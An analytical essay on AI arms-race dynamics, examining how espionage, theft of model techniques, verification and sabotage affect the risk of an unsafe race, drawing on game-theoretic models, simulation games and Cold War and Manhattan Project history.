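Teams that don't know each other's capabilities respond less to the same change. A weak team never learns that its position is hopeless, so it still has some reason to take risks, and a strong team never learns that it has room to be more careful. So as decisiveness falls, knowing each other's capabilities becomes safer than not knowing.

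Decisiveness also affects how much harm theft does. The table below applies Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations to the earlier example, in which theft halves a lead of 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and both sides know their relative positions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of disaster before the theft | Chance of disaster after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (Armstrong's assumption) | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 51% | 58% |
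| 5 | 15% | 19% |

Theft makes the race more dangerous in every row, but the increase shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4. The claim that theft eliminates a leader's safety margin therefore depends heavily on how likely the leader is to lose if it falls slightly behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax Armstrong's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The danger rises when the loser's precautions count too, because losers tend to be less careful and each state gains less from its own precautions when it also depends on the other's. This matters for technique theft, because a thief who runs a stolen model without its safeguards could cause a disaster even if he never takes the lead. The switch between private and shared knowledge already appears when only the winner's safety counts, so it comes from letting luck affect the outcome.

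According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness is low when developers have to search through many ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. AI has features of both. If making known kinds of models larger is enough, the company with the most compute has a decisive advantage, but if progress depends on a method nobody has found yet, a smaller competitor may find it first.

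Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues believe it rose during the development of the atomic bomb, as physicists became surer of how much uranium they needed. If AI development follows the same course, telling rivals where they stand would make the race safer in its early years but could make it more dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger by leading competitors to overestimate how much cutting corners would help them.

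Neither paper models espionage. In both, either all teams are informed or none are, and any information they have is correct. A spy usually informs only one side and may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave modelling espionage to future research.

### Does spying make a race more dangerous?

One argument for preventing AI espionage, even for people who don't care which programme wins, is that spying shortens the leader's lead, increases enmity and gives each side more information about the other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a shorter lead and greater enmity always make a race between informed rivals more dangerous, and having more information about the rival sometimes does too.

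The leader's safety level is lead / e, so doubling enmity lowers it as much as halving the lead does. If the leader in the example catches a spy who has stolen nothing, but the incident raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 67%.

It's hard to know how much spying increases enmity. Governments assume that others spy on them, and even allies spy on one another, so discovering one more agent may change little. Discovering one in an unexpectedly sensitive position matters more. In 1946 the exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, may have made international control of atomic weapons less likely. Rivals in an AI race, though, might already fear each other's victory so much that espionage adds little to their enmity.

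The argument is stronger against stealing a rival's techniques than against spying on its pace, because only theft shortens the rival's lead. A company that guarded its methods could still publish its progress, and its rivals would know how far behind they were without spying. But they would have to believe what it published, and a company that wanted to discourage competitors would have a reason to exaggerate.

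Complete secrecy also has a drawback, because a large lead makes a team more careful only if the team has some idea that it is ahead. A leader that knows nothing about its rival and prudently assumes the two are level will behave as if it had no lead. Under Armstrong's assumption that the higher score always wins, it will take no precautions. The teams in his model are less pessimistic. They judge how strong a rival is likely to be, so a team that knows it is strong expects to be ahead. Military planners may prefer to assume the worst, and accurate intelligence about a rival's pace could let them take more precautions.

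Shortening the lead might not be harmful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which each state gradually learns more about the technology and decides whether to use it now or wait until it can use it more safely. A state that hates its rival and is moderately far behind may deploy a dangerous version early because it sees no other way to win. Theft could reduce this danger by helping the state catch up, so that it can wait.

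This result holds only if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by gambling, Stafford and colleagues find that catching up makes the race more dangerous, as it would in Armstrong's model. The two models differ because the leader in Armstrong's always cuts its safety enough to discourage the laggard, while in Stafford's the laggard may gamble anyway. Theft by a desperate rival close behind could therefore reduce the danger, though any enmity the theft caused would increase it.

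The models also leave out most of what a government could do on learning that its rival was far ahead, such as cutting off the rival's supply of chips, sabotaging its data centres or starting a war. In Armstrong's formula, a large lead is the safest situation, because the leader can take full precautions and the laggard has no reason to overtake. But the laggard could still respond in one of these other ways. The models can still be useful, but their percentages cover only the danger of a disaster caused by carelessly built AI.

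### What players did in simulated races

Players in role-playing games can make moves that the equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and decided how to use their research capacity, and they could keep these choices secret. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice. The goal was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

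Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. Governments did most of the spying, but companies also spied. Players used both hacking and traditional methods, such as bribing employees. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, so a successful theft could immediately change the race. This often made the situation less stable. Some thefts led to attacks and others to negotiations. In other games nobody responded, and both sides went on to deploy their AI.

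Knowledge of a rival's progress could also lead to sabotage. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from reaching transformative AI. In one typical case, China and Tencent discovered that Alphabet was close and planned a joint cyber operation to either halt the project or steal its results. Neither of the race models discussed above allows for such an attack.

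The games also hint that openness can be calming. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up hacking power, and suggested that this may be because armies grow in public while hacking power can grow in secret. Players may also have felt that hacking broke fewer norms than military force, which would make them readier to use it.

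No team in these games ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Companies told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves until the end. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that a team with a large enough lead will take full precautions. But the paper does not report how far ahead the deploying teams were, and several teams often reached the goal on the same final turn, when leads were presumably small or zero. Each of those teams then had to roll separately for the safety of its own AI, and one failure was enough for the game to end badly. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the race, in which the loser can also cause a disaster.

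These findings are weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. Three people who had helped design Intelligence Rising ran the games and drew the lessons from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave every team a score for "cyber power", which encourages players to use it, and the games were mainly meant for teaching. Nobody ran matched games with and without theft, so it's impossible to say how much theft contributed to the instability. Players regularly chose theft when it was available, and they were at least well informed, since in 39 games some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

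## How observing a rival could support a conditional slowdown

The race models do not allow for a conditional slowdown, a bargain in which both sides slow down and each keeps its word because it can see the other doing the same. Each side enforces the bargain by being ready to race again, so no court is needed, but each needs some way of finding out what the other is doing.

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, and each month each country kept to the limit only if the other appeared to have done so the month before. If China secretly started a forbidden training run, it would gain ground until somebody noticed. Each month, a satellite image, a customs record or an informant might reveal the run. If that happened, the United States would drop its own limit and both countries would race. Knowing this, China would start the run only if it thought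 a temporary advantage was worth losing the slowdown.

The agreed limit matters as much as observing the rival. Without a limit, a rival that pulls ahead has broken no agreement, and a government that discovers this has no particular reason to respond with restraint.

### How likely detection has to be

Economists analyse such bargains as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. A programme's monthly payoff is R when both sides hold back, P when both race, and T when it races undetected while the other side holds back. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much next month matters compared with this month. Each month, the other side detects secret racing with probability q, and once it does, both sides race forever.

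Permanent restraint is worth R / (1 − d). Secret racing is worth V, where

V = T + d × [q × P / (1 − d) + (1 − q) × V].

The cheat collects T this month. Then either the other side catches him and he gets P from next month on, or it doesn't and he is back where he started. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P)).

The required chance of detection is higher when the rivals are more tempted to cheat or less patient, and lower when a race would hurt them more. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, so the numbers below are invented, with R = 3 and P = 1.

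| Monthly payoff from undetected racing (T) | Detection needed per month if d = 0.95 | Detection needed per month if d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 45% | 9% |

When T is 5 and the discount factor d is 0.95, cheating isn't worthwhile even if the cheat escapes detection for about 19 months on average. So monitoring can be quite poor if secret racing brings only modest gains. When T is 20, the other side has to catch the cheat in a little over two months on average. Once T exceeds 41, no amount of monitoring is enough at that discount factor, because a single month of racing is worth more than everything the cheat stands to lose.

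With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, a government values a payoff a year away at 54% of the same payoff today. The government may be impatient, or it may be patient but see a 5% chance each month that the contest will end for some unrelated reason.

The calculation also assumes that neither side knows when the contest will end. If both knew the final month, neither would have a reason to hold back in it, because the other side could not respond by abandoning its own restraint later. Expecting this, neither would hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, calls this the Chainstore Paradox. It could apply to AI if both governments came to expect superintelligence by a particular date and thought its arrival would end the contest.

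Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to race whatever happens, each does best by racing too, even with perfect detection. The folk theorem, a general result of this kind in game theory, shows that patient players in a repeated game can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, good and bad.

### False alarms and quick victories

Observers will sometimes mistake an honest side for a cheat. Say that this ends the slowdown with probability f each month, and let q be the chance that it ends in a month when somebody really is cheating. The required q then rises by f × (T − P) / (R − P), because a side that may lose the slowdown anyway has less to gain by behaving well. With the invented payoffs and d = 0.95, the requirement becomes:

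| Chance of a false alarm per month (f) | Detection needed if T = 5 | Detection needed if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 45% |
| 2% | 9% | 64% |
| 5% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 25% | More than 100%, so impossible |

Even if nobody cheated, a 2% false-alarm rate would end the slowdown after about four years on average. The two sides could instead race for a limited time after an alarm and then try restraint again. But a milder penalty deters less, so this is practical only when the temptation to cheat, T, is small. If the penalty is a year of racing, the detection rate needed (with no false alarms) rises from 5% to 11% when T is 5, and from 45% to 97% when T is 20.

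More seriously, a cheat might win before anyone catches him. The formula assumes that the other side can always respond to a breach by racing, but a large enough lead in AI could make that response useless. Suppose the cheat needs a certain number of undetected months to gain a decisive lead, worth 200 in total to him. By the same measure, permanent restraint is worth 60 and permanent racing is worth 20. Suppose also that T is 5, d is 0.95 and there are no false alarms.

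| Undetected months needed for a decisive lead | Detection needed per month |
|---|---|
| No decisive lead is possible | 5% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 3 | 41% |

At the original 5% chance of detection, a cheat who needed a year would have a 52% chance of finishing undetected. The risk of being caught therefore depends on how quickly the other side can detect cheating relative to how long the cheat needs. This favours limits on things that take a long time to prepare, such as new data centres, because the other side has more months in which to notice. A limit on research would be much harder to police, since a better method can run on chips that are already in place.

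### Whether there is a temptation to cheat

All of this assumes that racing in secret is better for a government than mutual restraint, at least for a while. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that for superintelligence. It argues that a race would expose even the leader to war with its rivals, loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. If governments understand this, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and would race only because it expected the other to.

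Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. The remaining payoffs are 2 and 0, and their argument requires that the lone racer gets the 2. (The printed table has them the other way round, which would make cooperation best no matter what the rival did.) A state that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p does better by cooperating when

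10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/9.

So an 11% chance that the rival cooperates would be enough. In terms of the repeated game, T is below R, so neither side would gain by racing while the other cooperates, and detection isn't needed to deter it. Observation would still help by reassuring each side that the other isn't racing out of fear.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which such reassurance could change a government's mind. In it, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence that it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it regards as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, because the risk is 10% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Evidence that lowered its estimate for China below 10% would reverse the decision. Intelligence on China's pace could supply that evidence,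 although it could equally raise the estimate.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether leaders would see the danger to themselves. The role-players in Intelligence Rising, who mostly knew the field, never delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race is dangerous for everyone in it, but they point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so different governments will probably judge the balance of power differently. If just one government thought it could win safely, the trust dilemma would turn back into a contest in which cheating is advantageous. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states that know each other to be rational may need verification mainly to get trust started, but that seems optimistic when the states may not agree about the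 payoffs.

### Models in which leaks help both sides

In the repeated game, players detect a breach only after it happens. Several economists and computer scientists have studied what happens when the plans themselves leak.

The simplest case comes from Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. Two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward r, while a lawsuit costs its target a large penalty p, so each firm would normally sue. But each has to discuss the decision with its board, and it believes that an intention to sue will leak with probability ε, in which case the other firm will sue as well. Suing is then a bad idea if

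p × ε > r.

If the reward is 1 and the penalty 30, a 4% chance of a leak is enough to keep both firms out of court. Halpern and Pass briefly suggest that two countries might therefore benefit from spying on each other. Unlike the earlier formula, this one doesn't require many future rounds, because the other firm learns of the plan in time to respond in the same round. An informant inside an AI programme would likewise have to report his employer's intention to break a limit before the training run had produced anything. The result also depends on what the firms believe will happen after a leak. Halpern and Pass deliberately avoid modelling the chain of leaks and responses, which could go on indefinitely.

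Matsui (1989), in *Information leakage forces cooperation*, applies the idea to an infinitely repeated game between two players. As Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2019) describe the game in *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information*, there is a small, known probability that, before play starts, one or both players will learn the other's complete strategy and get a chance to revise their own. Fan and colleagues call the game zero-sum, which can't be right if cooperation is to benefit both players. Matsui concludes that the possibility of a leak rules out equilibria in which both players remain stuck with a bad outcome.

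Two states might race forever because each expects the other to. Either could add a secret clause to its plan under which it will stop racing if the other side makes an odd, burdensome gesture that only someone who had read the plan would make. The clause has almost no downside if nobody reads it. If the rival's spy does read it, the rival makes the gesture and both are better off. So racing unconditionally is no longer the best plan.

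The assumptions are strong, because the spy must learn the entire strategy for all future circumstances at the outset and make no mistakes. Governments rarely have such a plan, and the one they have may not survive a change of leader. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a leaked internal decision to match any slowdown the rival makes. The rival would learn from the leak that its restraint would be matched, which it could not learn from satellites.

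In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) model games in which only one player can spy, by buying noisy information about how his opponent has decided to respond. One of their examples is the chain-store game, in which a shop threatens a price war against any newcomer. The newcomer ordinarily ignores the threat, because once he has entered the market a price war would hurt the shop too. If he can spy, he may discover that the shop has decided to fight. Solan and Yariv find that the newcomer will spy in such games exactly when the shop would get a different payoff if it could commit openly in advance, so spying is a substitute for a believable promise or threat.

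Spying could help with a conditional slowdown, where each side wants the other to believe both "we will hold back if you do" and "we will race if you don't". But it doesn't guarantee peace in the model from *Games with Espionage*. In the working-paper version (Solan and Yariv, 1998), when spying is cheap enough, some shops fight a newcomer and others accommodate it. If all the shops did the same thing, there would be nothing to learn by spying. The model also covers a single encounter with one spy, whereas two AI powers would watch each other for years.

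Fan and colleagues draw the distinction that matters most for AI, between spying on a firm's technology, which hurts that firm, and spying on its actions, which may benefit both firms. In their model, a spy reports one firm's price before the other sets its own. The first firm has a reason to set a high price because it knows its rival will see it and follow, and both can earn more at their customers' expense. A firm with low costs may lose from being spied on, because its rival responds to its low price with another low price. Yet it can't profitably escape by delaying its decision or dismissing the spy, because its rival will infer that its costs are low. A laboratory that suddenly hid everything during a slowdown might have the same problem.

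Noise in a spy's reports makes the theory more fragile than the papers' titles suggest. Fan and colleagues cite a 1995 result by the economist Kyle Bagwell that even the slightest noise makes a report worthless if the spy's employer can already work out what the target will do, because he will put any contrary report down to error. In a slowdown, a government that was certain of its rival's honesty would dismiss its own agent's warning, and the rival, foreseeing this, could cheat. The problem goes away when there is real doubt about the target, for instance about its costs or how much it wants to win, as is surely normal between the United States and China.

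### Whether a spy's report is good enough

These models assume that the players know they may be watched, but real spies work hard to keep their targets from knowing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secretly gained the ability to watch his target. The target communicates honestly when sure that nobody is listening, but becomes guarded when in doubt. A spy who is listening therefore always waits, which encourages the target to be more open, and exploits that openness later.

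This is a model of wartime intelligence, but its logic weakens the case for espionage as reassurance. A state with an excellent source inside a rival laboratory may prefer to save him for a crisis instead of using him to police a slowdown. Such a source also doesn't deter cheating, because q in the formula has to be the chance of detection as the potential cheat sees it, and a laboratory that doesn't suspect an agent won't take him into account. Satellites are a better deterrent because everyone knows they are there.

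Suppose the agent reports a breach and his government wants to act on it. The government can't show the other side its evidence without risking the agent's life, or at least his usefulness. It could abandon its own restraint without explanation, but an innocent rival would see an unprovoked breach and respond in kind, while a guilty one could deny everything, and third countries would have no way to tell who cheated first.

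Economists have studied the same difficulty in price-fixing cartels, where each firm has only private indications that another is cheating. Aoyagi (2005) notes that without a public signal the firms can't all start the punishment at the same time, so it is natural for them to communicate. Many cartels have used trade associations to do this. In theory, private information may be enough. Sugaya (2012) proved that very patient players can sustain any reasonable outcome, including full cooperation, if each receives a rich enough variety of signals. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but two suspicious governments might not find them or recognise them in each other's behaviour.

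A more practical answer is to use the secret report to find evidence that a government can show to others. If an agent names a building, his government can photograph it by satellite, or demand an inspection if the agreement permits one. In February 1993 American officials showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite photographs of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon in North Korea. The photographs persuaded the board's member governments to call for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

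The rival might also fake the report. It could feed false information to an agent it had discovered, or stage a slowdown for his benefit. Take a government that is 80% sure its rival is keeping an agreement, and whose agent then reports that it is. If he would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the government should now be 93% sure. But if the rival may have turned him, so that he would give the same report 90% of the time when it was false, the government should be only 81% sure. The report is then nearly useless. (These numbers, again, are invented.)

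Fan and colleagues examine the corresponding case in their price model, where the spy may secretly serve the firm he is supposed to watch. The other firm has to judge from the price he reports how likely he is to be lying. It can learn something from the report, but it cannot work out the whole truth in any equilibrium. Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014), in *Entry and espionage with noisy signals*, likewise allow a monopolist to manipulate what a potential competitor's intelligence system observes. They find that the monopolist benefits from being spied on if both sides know how accurate the system is. This condition is hard to meet in AI, since a laboratory seldom knows how good a foreign agent's access is.

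It is harder to deceive several sources at once than to deceive one. A laboratory that had identified a foreign agent could tell the agent that its largest cluster was idle, but it would also have to make the cluster's power use and cooling match the story. It could more easily lie about its research decisions, because the rival would have nothing outside the building to check the agent's account against.

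### The law and the 1972 agreements

States punish the spies they catch, but they have never agreed to ban espionage between themselves. Christopher Baker argued in a 2003 law review article, *Tolerance of International Espionage*, that this tolerance helps states cooperate. Treaties seldom include enough inspection to satisfy their members, and spying lets each member check the others for itself. A state that can do this will join agreements it would otherwise consider too risky. On this view, international law neither approves nor prohibits espionage but leaves it available for this purpose.

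A government might tolerate some spying for this reason, but the argument doesn't protect the spy, and it applies only to spying that reveals whether a state is complying. Copying model weights doesn't verify anything that a less harmful method couldn't.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union went beyond tolerating surveillance by machines and agreed to protect it. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. Both relied on "national technical means" of verification, which neither text defined but which refers to a state's own satellites and sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. The treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which either side could raise a suspicion privately.

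These provisions met several of the objections to espionage. Both sides knew that satellites were watching, the satellites photographed objects such as missile silos, and either side could take a complaint to the commission before abandoning the agreement. The clause covered only monitoring consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, so it would not have protected a human agent in a missile factory. An equivalent clause for AI would presumably cover a satellite above a data centre but not an engineer spying inside one.

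### Inspections that reveal too much

States have rarely limited their weapons, which is puzzling if arms races are expensive and mutual observation makes restraint possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers an explanation. As Katzke and Futerman summarise it, an inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. An inspector who confirms that a country has no forbidden missiles may also learn how weak its other defences are, or where to aim in a war. If no inspection can meet both requirements, the states arm instead. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

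Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked which technologies make the trade-off worst. According to Katzke and Futerman's account, two properties matter: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely a country uses the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are alike, and a close look reveals more when the technology is used everywhere. AI in general is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

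Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do better, because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see anyway, and because no country yet depends on a superintelligence. States could reduce the exposure further by keeping military AI in different buildings from the large training clusters. Katzke and Futerman concede that this may change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

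Their case is strong for observing the building but weaker for observing what goes on inside it, because a satellite can't tell a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial work. An observer needs to look at the work itself, which makes the trade-off especially severe. An agent with enough access to confirm what a laboratory is training may also be able to copy the weights, whereas a Soviet inspector who counted American missiles couldn't leave with one.

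The repeated game gives a rough idea of how much theft by observers could weaken a slowdown. Suppose the observers on whom the slowdown depends also steal things worth 1 a month to the side they watch, so R falls from 3 to 2. With T = 5 and d = 0.95, the monthly chance of detection needed to sustain the slowdown rises from 5% to 16%. With T = 20, it rises from 45% to 95%. An agent who made breaches much easier to detect could therefore still make the slowdown less stable if he stole enough.

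However, Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. If so, a secret sprint gains less, and T may fall by more than R. In the invented example, lowering T from 20 to 5 with R unchanged would reduce the required detection from 45% to 5%. But a programme that expects its discoveries to be stolen may also refuse any pause that would give the thieves time to catch up. The leader has the most to lose from theft, and its slowdown would matter most.

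Agreed verification can avoid some of this by limiting what the observer sees. For example, sensors on a data centre's power supply might show, without giving anyone access to the weights, that no large training run had taken place. States can't impose a similar limit on an agent. An intelligence service that has placed someone inside a rival laboratory is unlikely to tell him to report only the training schedule.

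Researchers who have designed AI agreements therefore tend to treat intelligence as a supplement to other checks, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues do in their six-layer scheme. Katzke and Futerman likewise want satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips to back one another up. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control. In such a system, intelligence is most useful for finding undeclared sites, since sensors and auditors can only check known ones.

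### Sabotage as the other response

A state that discovers a rival pulling ahead can also sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their deterrence scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this threat. Like a conditional slowdown, the scheme requires states to watch one another and respond when one goes too far, but the response is to disable that state's project rather than race against it.

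The harsher response deters more. Suppose a breach leads to sabotage and counter-sabotage worth −5 a month to each side, compared with 1 for an ordinary race. With T = 20 and d = 0.95, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 45% to 11%. But false alarms do much more harm. If there is a 2% chance each month that one sets off the sabotage, an honest side's expected payoff falls from 60 to about 16, which is less than the 20 it would get from an ordinary race. A false-alarm rate that high seems plausible, given how hard it is to judge a rival's progress from outside.

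A trailing state may also sabotage a leader that has broken no agreement, because it fears what the leader will be able to do next, as players in Intelligence Rising did. If the threat of sabotage led states to accept inspections, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope, it would support a negotiated slowdown. Until states agree on a limit, however, the leader has no obvious way to show that it shouldn't be a target.

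Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. If rivals can spy on the project, they can steal its research and prevent it from securing a lead. If they can't, they may attack it for fear of being left behind. They might hold off if they thought they could win, but they would think so only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

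A rival may be able to observe a project without being able to steal from it, which complicates the dilemma. A rival that could see a data centre being built but could not copy the weights would know that it was falling behind and have no way to catch up. That is the most dangerous combination for the leader. The safest kind of observation would show a rival that the leader was keeping to a limit, which requires the leader to have accepted one.

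### The US–China dialogue

By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had taken a first step towards talking about such limits. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement, which The Express Tribune reported, called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

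An incident channel could make false alarms less dangerous. If one government saw a sudden surge of activity or suffered an attack by an AI system, it could ask the other for an explanation before assuming the worst. The Standing Consultative Commission played a similar role for missiles, among its other duties, but it had a treaty to interpret, which set numerical limits and in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A channel and a dialogue set no limits and give neither government a right to verify them, so each still has to rely on its own intelligence to find out how fast the other is moving.

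## What past rivals did when they learned how far the other side had got

The United States twice discovered in the twentieth century that a feared rival was far behind, first in building an atomic bomb and then in deploying long-range missiles. Neither discovery stopped the American programme. The Soviet Union learned from its spies in the 1940s that the Americans were far ahead, and it raced to catch up. In 1983 a British agent in the KGB reported that Soviet leaders feared an attack, which may have made Western leaders more careful. These four cases are too few to establish whether knowing a rival's progress leads to restraint, but they show some of what prevents it.

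### Germany's atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments in Germany led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that their former colleagues were building a bomb with all of German industry behind them. Many thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that equally good scientists would have made equal progress. The warning also supported his case for a larger American effort. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and kept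 only a modest research programme.

The Allies learned only gradually how far the German bomb project had got. British intelligence had a source in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the project was going nowhere. They could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its most prominent physicist, all too easily, and they saw no sign of factories on the scale a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough uranium. He wanted proof that Germany had no serious bomb project, and it is very hard for spies to prove that something doesn't exist.

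Groves had his own intelligence mission, Alsos. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany, questioning physicists and seizing papers. In late November 1944 the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring, when his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of the uranium available in Europe.

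Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. He was the only scientist to leave the project once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his later essay on leaving, he describes why others with similar doubts stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. But he thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

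Rotblat's departure couldn't easily influence anyone else, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The chief also had a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that many of the details were invented, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. Rotblat agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

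By then the project's leaders had other reasons to continue. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he described the race in the past tense, but he didn't suggest stopping. Rotblat recalled Groves saying that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though the historian Barton Bernstein has questioned Rotblat's memory. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, observes that many project scientists began to fear what would happen after the war as they became less afraid of a German bomb.

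Alsos had set out to measure Germany's nuclear progress. By the time it entered Germany in February 1945, it was also trying to slow Soviet progress by keeping German scientists and nuclear materials out of Soviet hands. An important plant at Oranienburg lay in the planned Soviet zone, where American troops couldn't reach it first. At Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed it on 15 March.

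Hastings-Woodhouse cites this history as a warning. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. As an example, she says the project accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. But the test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so a mistaken fear of Germany doesn't explain why the project's leaders accepted that risk when they did, though it may explain why the project began in a hurry.

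The Germans knew even less about their rivals. Goudsmit had orders not to tell captured scientists anything about the American project, according to The New York Review of Books. After the war the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy, writing about the recordings, say the men believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. German leaders had not tried to build a bomb partly because they thought nobody else was likely to succeed. Knowing in 1942 how confident the Americans were would have removed that reason, so their ignorance probably helped to keep Germany from trying.

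### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The CIA (1975) later blamed the dispute on a major gap in information, which the agencies did not close until late 1961.

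American intelligence agencies were unsure how fast the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), as their joint National Intelligence Estimates show. In one estimate from early 1960, they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961. In a later one, they considered three possible Soviet programmes and concluded that either of the two largest could threaten America's bomber bases by the beginning of 1961. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record how much the agencies disagreed that year. By the late summer of 1961, according to a memorandum that the State Department has published, officials thought even their latest figure was probably too high.

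| When the estimate was made | Soviet ICBMs expected or thought ready to launch in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | CIA 150; Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) |

The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, consistently gave higher figures than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. This could happen without any service lying, because analysts had so little evidence that they had to guess what Soviet planners would want, and each service could choose the guess that suited it.

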